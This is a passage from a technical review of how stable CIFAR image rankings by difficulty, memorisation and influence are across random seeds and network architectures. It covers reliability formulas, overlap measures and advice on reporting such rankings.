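This shows that the rankings are stable, but they may still be inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that one gradient-based method was much steadier than leave-one-out retraining itself, which they treat as a sign of overconfidence. A single run also cannot show how much the starting weights matter, and these were the larger source of noise in their experiments.

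Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, compare the distribution of outputs over seeds with and without a training example. They measure the change in mean, the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is roughly how far the outputs in one must move to match the other. The ordinary LDS tests only predictions of the mean. In a small regression problem, removing one data point hardly moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

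They then ranked random subsets of MNIST by how much removing each one changed a small network's outputs. The top tenth by mean shared 54% of its subsets with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance and 11% with the top tenth by variance, about what chance would give. The evidence is limited because they used no CIFAR-10 data and seem to have ranked only 20 subsets, so the top tenth is just two of them. If they used 50 seeds per subset, as in their related experiments, each variance estimate would also have an error of about 20%, which could change the order of similar subsets.

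Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that influence methods can predict leave-one-out retraining. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and compared the predicted and actual effects of removing single training examples on one output. The effects were real but much smaller than the training noise, so the correlation between individual runs was close to 0. It rose as they averaged over more seeds, approaching 0.9 with hundreds of seeds.

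The same experiment on CIFAR-10 would take far more computation. By the rough calculation above, a correlation of 0.9 requires about 180,000 runs for each typical training image removed, or about a week per image on one GPU with Jordan's fast recipe. A training image that strongly affects a test image, such as a near-duplicate, should stand out after far fewer runs.

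## Whether the same images stand out across seeds and architectures

Training noise affects rankings of images as well as tests of influence methods. Researchers usually rank the CIFAR-10 training images by difficulty, memorisation or influence to learn something about the data, such as which photographs are atypical. But the ranking may partly reflect the seeds of a few runs or the network's architecture. To find out, researchers repeat the ranking with new seeds and with other architectures, and check whether changing the architecture alters the ranking more than changing the seeds does.

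With enough runs, the choice of seeds has almost no effect on an image's score. Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 networks, and the membership inference scores from one half correlated at 0.9998 with those from the other. However, most published rankings of CIFAR-10 images come from about five or ten runs.

### How far images move between runs

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. They calculated eight difficulty scores for every training image, including forgetting counts, GraNd, EL2N and the average loss during training. They averaged each score over five runs, repeated this with another five, and compared the two image rankings.

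The median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places in the ranking (3% to 10% of the dataset), depending on the score. Between 5% and 20% of all images switched between the easier and harder halves. A pruning study that deletes the easier 25,000 images would therefore replace 1,250 to 5,000 of them if it used new seeds.

Scores for hard images generally varied more from run to run than scores for easy ones. Easy images changed rank too, because their scores are so close together. If thousands of images have nearly the same low error, a tiny change in one image's error can move it past hundreds of others. Kwok and colleagues conclude that most images have no consistent rank, whichever score is used.

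Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, trained eight ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and estimated each score's reliability, the share of its variance between images that would reappear with a new seed, with the rest being seed noise. Single-run reliability was 0.55 for EL2N and 0.79 for dynamic uncertainty, which measures how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates between epochs.

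If one run has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $K$ runs has reliability

$$\rho_K=\frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}.$$

This is also the correlation to expect between two separate averages of $K$ runs. If the averages follow a joint normal distribution, the share of images that change sides in a half-and-half split is $\arccos(\rho_K)/\pi$. Together, the two formulas give these rough figures for CIFAR-10:

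| Runs per average | Reliability, EL2N | Images that change sides | Reliability, dynamic uncertainty | Images that change sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 31% | 0.79 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 17% | 0.95 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 13% | 0.97 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 9% | 0.99 | 5% |

The values for five runs fall within the range that Kwok and colleagues measured with a different network. Improvement is slow beyond five runs, and getting the EL2N figure down to 5% would take about 66 runs.

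A single reliability figure for the whole dataset doesn't show the difference between easy and hard images. For EL2N on CIFAR-10, Li and Ni found a rank correlation of 0.74 between an image's average score and the variance of that score over the eight seeds, compared with 0.10 for dynamic uncertainty. EL2N is therefore noisiest for the hardest images, which a study of memorisation or wrong labels needs to identify.

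### What the scores have in common

The scores rank images in broadly similar ways when averaged over many runs. Kwok and colleagues compared their eight scores, averaged over 40 runs, with two published by other researchers, and all the rank correlations were above 0.6. In a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combinations of scores that vary most across images, one component accounted for about 85% of the variation. All ten scores had almost equal weight in it, so it amounts to a general measure of difficulty. Four more components, each tied mostly to one score, accounted for about 10%.

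With five runs, ranking the images by this shared component was about as unstable as ranking them by a typical single score. This is probably because scores from the same run share much of that run's noise, so combining them averages out little of it. For example, GraNd scores from one run predicted that run's EL2N scores better than GraNd scores averaged over all the runs did.

Shared noise can also make two scores seem more alike than they are. Li and Ni avoided this by taking EL2N from one run and dynamic uncertainty from another, then correcting for the noise in each. On CIFAR-10 the corrected correlation averaged 0.94, so the two scores measure nearly the same thing.

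This doesn't settle whether memorisation scores measure the same shared difficulty. Kwok and colleagues scored images only in networks that had trained on them, whereas memorisation depends on how networks classify an image when it is left out of training. They suggest that difficulty for left-out images may be a second dimension.

Later evidence suggests that memorisation scores and training-time scores are closely related. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) compared memorisation scores with the probability that a network gives the correct class, averaged over training epochs. The rank correlation was −0.80 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Paul and colleagues found no such link on CIFAR-100, which now looks like an exception. Even with a correlation of this strength, the two rankings can differ on many of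 the top images, so training-time scores are better for sorting a dataset roughly than for identifying its most memorised images.

### Telling a ResNet from a VGG with eight images

Kwok and colleagues also tested whether the design of a network changes which images are hard. They trained 20 networks of each of several variants, including a ResNet-20 four times as wide, the deeper ResNet-34, a VGG-16 a quarter as wide, and the shallower VGG-11. For each image and each pair of designs, they ran a t-test, which divides the difference between the two average scores by its standard error:

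$$t=\frac{\bar s_A-\bar s_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2/n_A+\sigma_B^2/n_B}}.$$

Here $\bar s$ is the image's average score under a design, $\sigma^2$ is its variance between runs and $n$ is the number of runs. If an image's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, 20 runs of each design give a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference between the designs. A difference of 0.2 is more than six standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be chance.

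The method comes from genetics, where researchers test many positions in the genome to find those that differ between people with and without a disease. Testing many positions or images produces false alarms, so the threshold must be much stricter than usual. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 50,000 images below 1%, each image needs a p-value below 0.0000002.

Many images passed such a threshold. The differences were larger between a ResNet and a VGG than between a shallower and a deeper ResNet. Network size explained little, since some pairs of similarly sized networks also differed a lot.

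The researchers then trained a logistic classifier to tell VGG-16 from ResNet-20 using only the scores of the eight images most sensitive to architecture. For most types of score, it identified all 20 further runs correctly. Classifiers trained on eight random images did worse, and those trained on the eight least sensitive images did no better than chance. The sensitive images were also visibly harder than the insensitive ones.

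This is good evidence that architecture has an effect beyond training noise, but weak evidence of how large the effect is on a typical image. The eight images are the most extreme of 50,000, and a significance test can detect a difference too small to change an image's rank much. Kwok and colleagues nonetheless warn against comparing scores from different models, because most images' scores depend on the model.

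With few runs, noise from the random seed can look like an effect of architecture. The EL2N scores of two ResNet-18 networks trained with different seeds correlate at only about 0.55. A correlation of 0.50 between one ResNet and one VGG would therefore be almost as high as the noise allows, even though it looks like strong disagreement.

### Memorised images and influential pairs

Feldman and Zhang asked the same question about memorisation and influence, but only on CIFAR-100. They estimated both with ResNet-50, using 2,000 networks trained on random subsets, and repeated the estimates with a new batch of ResNet-50 networks and with ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet. They then listed the images or pairs above a threshold for each architecture and compared the lists using the Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

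$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two lists of 100 images that share 82 have a similarity of 82/118, or about 0.69. The measure is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists that share no images.

The new batch of ResNet-50 networks shows how much disagreement to expect from noise alone. The lists of memorised images agreed closely at nearly every threshold. Agreement fell only near a score of 1, even though the estimates hardly differed, because the lists there are short and a few changes have a large effect.

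The lists of influential pairs agreed less. Their similarity was about 0.7 at Feldman and Zhang's threshold of 0.15 and dropped sharply at thresholds around 0.1. Noise is a bigger problem here because nearly all of the five million same-class pairs have an influence close to zero. With 2,000 networks, the standard deviation of an estimate is at most about 0.024. If every pair had this much noise and no true influence, about 100,000 pairs would exceed 0.05, about 100 would exceed 0.10, and practically none would exceed 0.15.

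The other architectures also gave similar lists, which differed more when an architecture's accuracy was further from ResNet-50's. This makes sense because the average memorisation score equals the gap between training and held-out accuracy. An architecture that is 10 points less accurate on new images but still fits its training set has an average score about 0.1 higher, so more of its images pass a fixed threshold.

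Different list lengths limit the Jaccard similarity even if both architectures rank the images identically. If one architecture has 18,000 images above the threshold and another has 12,000, the similarity cannot exceed 0.67, even when every image on the shorter list is also on the longer one. Comparing the top 10,000 images from each architecture would avoid this. Feldman and Zhang conclude that memorisation estimates may not depend much on architecture if the accuracies are similar. Their evidence supports this for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, but they did not test it on CIFAR-10.

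Changing a network's size can also change its memorisation scores. Kozal and colleagues found that widening a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 soon stopped raising the average score, but the number of images with the highest scores kept growing. Scores were lower for the deeper ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, but those networks overfitted. Overfitting normally widens the gap between training and held-out accuracy, which should raise the average score, so this result is hard to interpret. Lukasik and colleagues also found that larger networks memorise some images more than smaller ones do, so a list of the most memorised images from a small network may miss them.

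Membership inference gives much less stable lists of images. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues cite earlier work in which six attacks, including LiRA, flagged different images from run to run. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the Jaccard similarity between runs was below 0.4, so two lists of equal length shared fewer than 57% of their images. Only a simple loss-based attack was consistent.

### Using a small network to predict a larger one

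Researchers often calculate influence on a small network because it takes less compute, and assume that the results apply to a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this with ResNet-18 networks of eight widths, from a sixteenth of the normal width to eight times it. On CIFAR-10, the narrowest has about 45,000 parameters and the widest about 714 million.

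Researchers trained eight networks of each width on CIFAR-10 and calculated TRAK scores from them. They used the scores from each width to predict the outputs of the widest networks after retraining on random subsets of the training data, and used the LDS to measure how good the predictions were. The LDS fell sharply only when the smaller networks were more than 1,000 times smaller than the widest. A quarter-width ResNet-18 is about at that limit by parameter count. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller.

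These LDS values are low at every width, which weakens the conclusion, because scores from a small and a large network could each have an LDS of 0.2 while predicting different parts of the variation. Khaddaj and colleagues compared the most helpful and most harmful training images for some test images and found a large overlap between widths. However, TRAK scores partly reflect the architecture rather than what a network has learned. ResNet-18 networks of different widths process images in much the same way, so the transfer may not extend to a VGG or a transformer.

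A second experiment avoids TRAK's errors by measuring retrained networks directly. It compares ResNet-18 at a quarter of its normal width with a version at twice the normal width, which has 64 times as many parameters. For each of four CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers removed various parts of the training set, such as random images, the images most similar to the test image, or up to three quarters of its class. They then trained eight networks of each width on the remaining images and averaged their margins on the test image. Across these training sets, the small network's average margin was roughly linear in the large one's.

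The result is more direct, but it covers only four test images, and some of the removals were very large. Deleting most of the ships will lower the margin of a test ship in almost any network, so a drop in both networks is weak evidence that the same few photographs of ships matter to both.

Even inaccurate small models can be useful. In the same paper's experiments with language models, some small models did no better than random guessing on a task, yet their losses still correlated with those of a much larger model as the training data changed. This is consistent with Feldman and Zhang, because lower accuracy changes the size of the estimates, and so which of them pass a fixed threshold, while a correlation depends only on how the estimates vary together.

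### Vision transformers and pretrained networks

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks trained from scratch. Zhao and colleagues also estimated CIFAR-10 memorisation scores for two vision transformers, ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Both models were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10. Their score distributions resembled ResNet-18's, with most images near zero and a long tail of memorised ones, though the average was slightly lower.

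Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower average to pretraining and to the transformers' ability to use the whole image at once. Their experiment cannot separate the two effects, because the transformers were pretrained and the ResNet-18 was not. Pretraining alone could explain the lower average. The million ImageNet photographs used in pretraining may include ships from unusual angles, in which case the network would need to memorise fewer of the unusual ships in CIFAR-10.

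Two architectures can have similar distributions of memorisation scores without giving high scores to the same images. For example, each could memorise 3,000 images with none in common. Zhao and colleagues report the distributions but not how much the sets of high-scoring images overlap, which they could calculate from the scores they already have.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) ranks CIFAR-10 images by density, roughly how probable each image is under a model. Very different models gave similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.89 for the pairs the paper describes, and the rankings also agreed with simple measures of image complexity such as JPEG compression. The exception was DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a large collection of images. Density does not measure difficulty or influence, so the DINOv2 result is only a hint that pretraining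 could change which images stand out.

### What a careful study should report

A study that publishes a list of hard or memorised CIFAR-10 images should state how many runs it averaged for each score and how reliable that average is. Two runs over 50,000 images are enough for a rough estimate of reliability, and the formula for the reliability of an average then gives the number of additional runs needed. With a fast recipe like Jordan's, 66 runs take less than four minutes on one GPU, so there is little reason to stop at five for a network that small.

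Each image should also have a range of ranks, which a researcher can calculate without further training by resampling the existing runs with replacement and ranking the images again for each sample. If an image's range crosses the cut-off for a list, its place on that list is uncertain. The ranges will be too rough to be useful if there are only a few runs.

To show that a list of images that stand out doesn't depend on one network design, the study needs a second architecture with similar accuracy. The researcher should measure the overlap between equally long lists from the two architectures, then compare it with the overlap between lists from two batches of networks with the original architecture. If the two overlaps are similar, the design probably makes little difference to the list.

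Correlations between architectures need a correction for noise, usually made by dividing the measured correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_A\rho_B}$, where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the reliabilities of the two averages. For example, a measured correlation of 0.70 between averages with reliabilities of 0.86 becomes 0.81. The correction can fail badly when the reliabilities are low or there are few images. When Li and Ni applied it to two difficulty scores within each class of CIFAR-100, using two seeds, it gave impossible correlations, above 1 in absolute value, for 70 of the 100 classes. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then using the upper ends of their confidence ranges in the formula.

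Choosing pairs by a threshold also makes their influence look larger than it is. Suppose the threshold is 0.15, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02, and 1,000 pairs have a true influence of 0.13 while 300 have 0.17. About 160 of the weaker pairs would pass by luck and about 50 of the stronger ones would fail. Nearly 40% of the selected pairs would then have a true influence below the threshold. The remedy is to choose the pairs with half of the networks and estimate their influence with the other half, though each estimate then has about 1.4 times as much noise.
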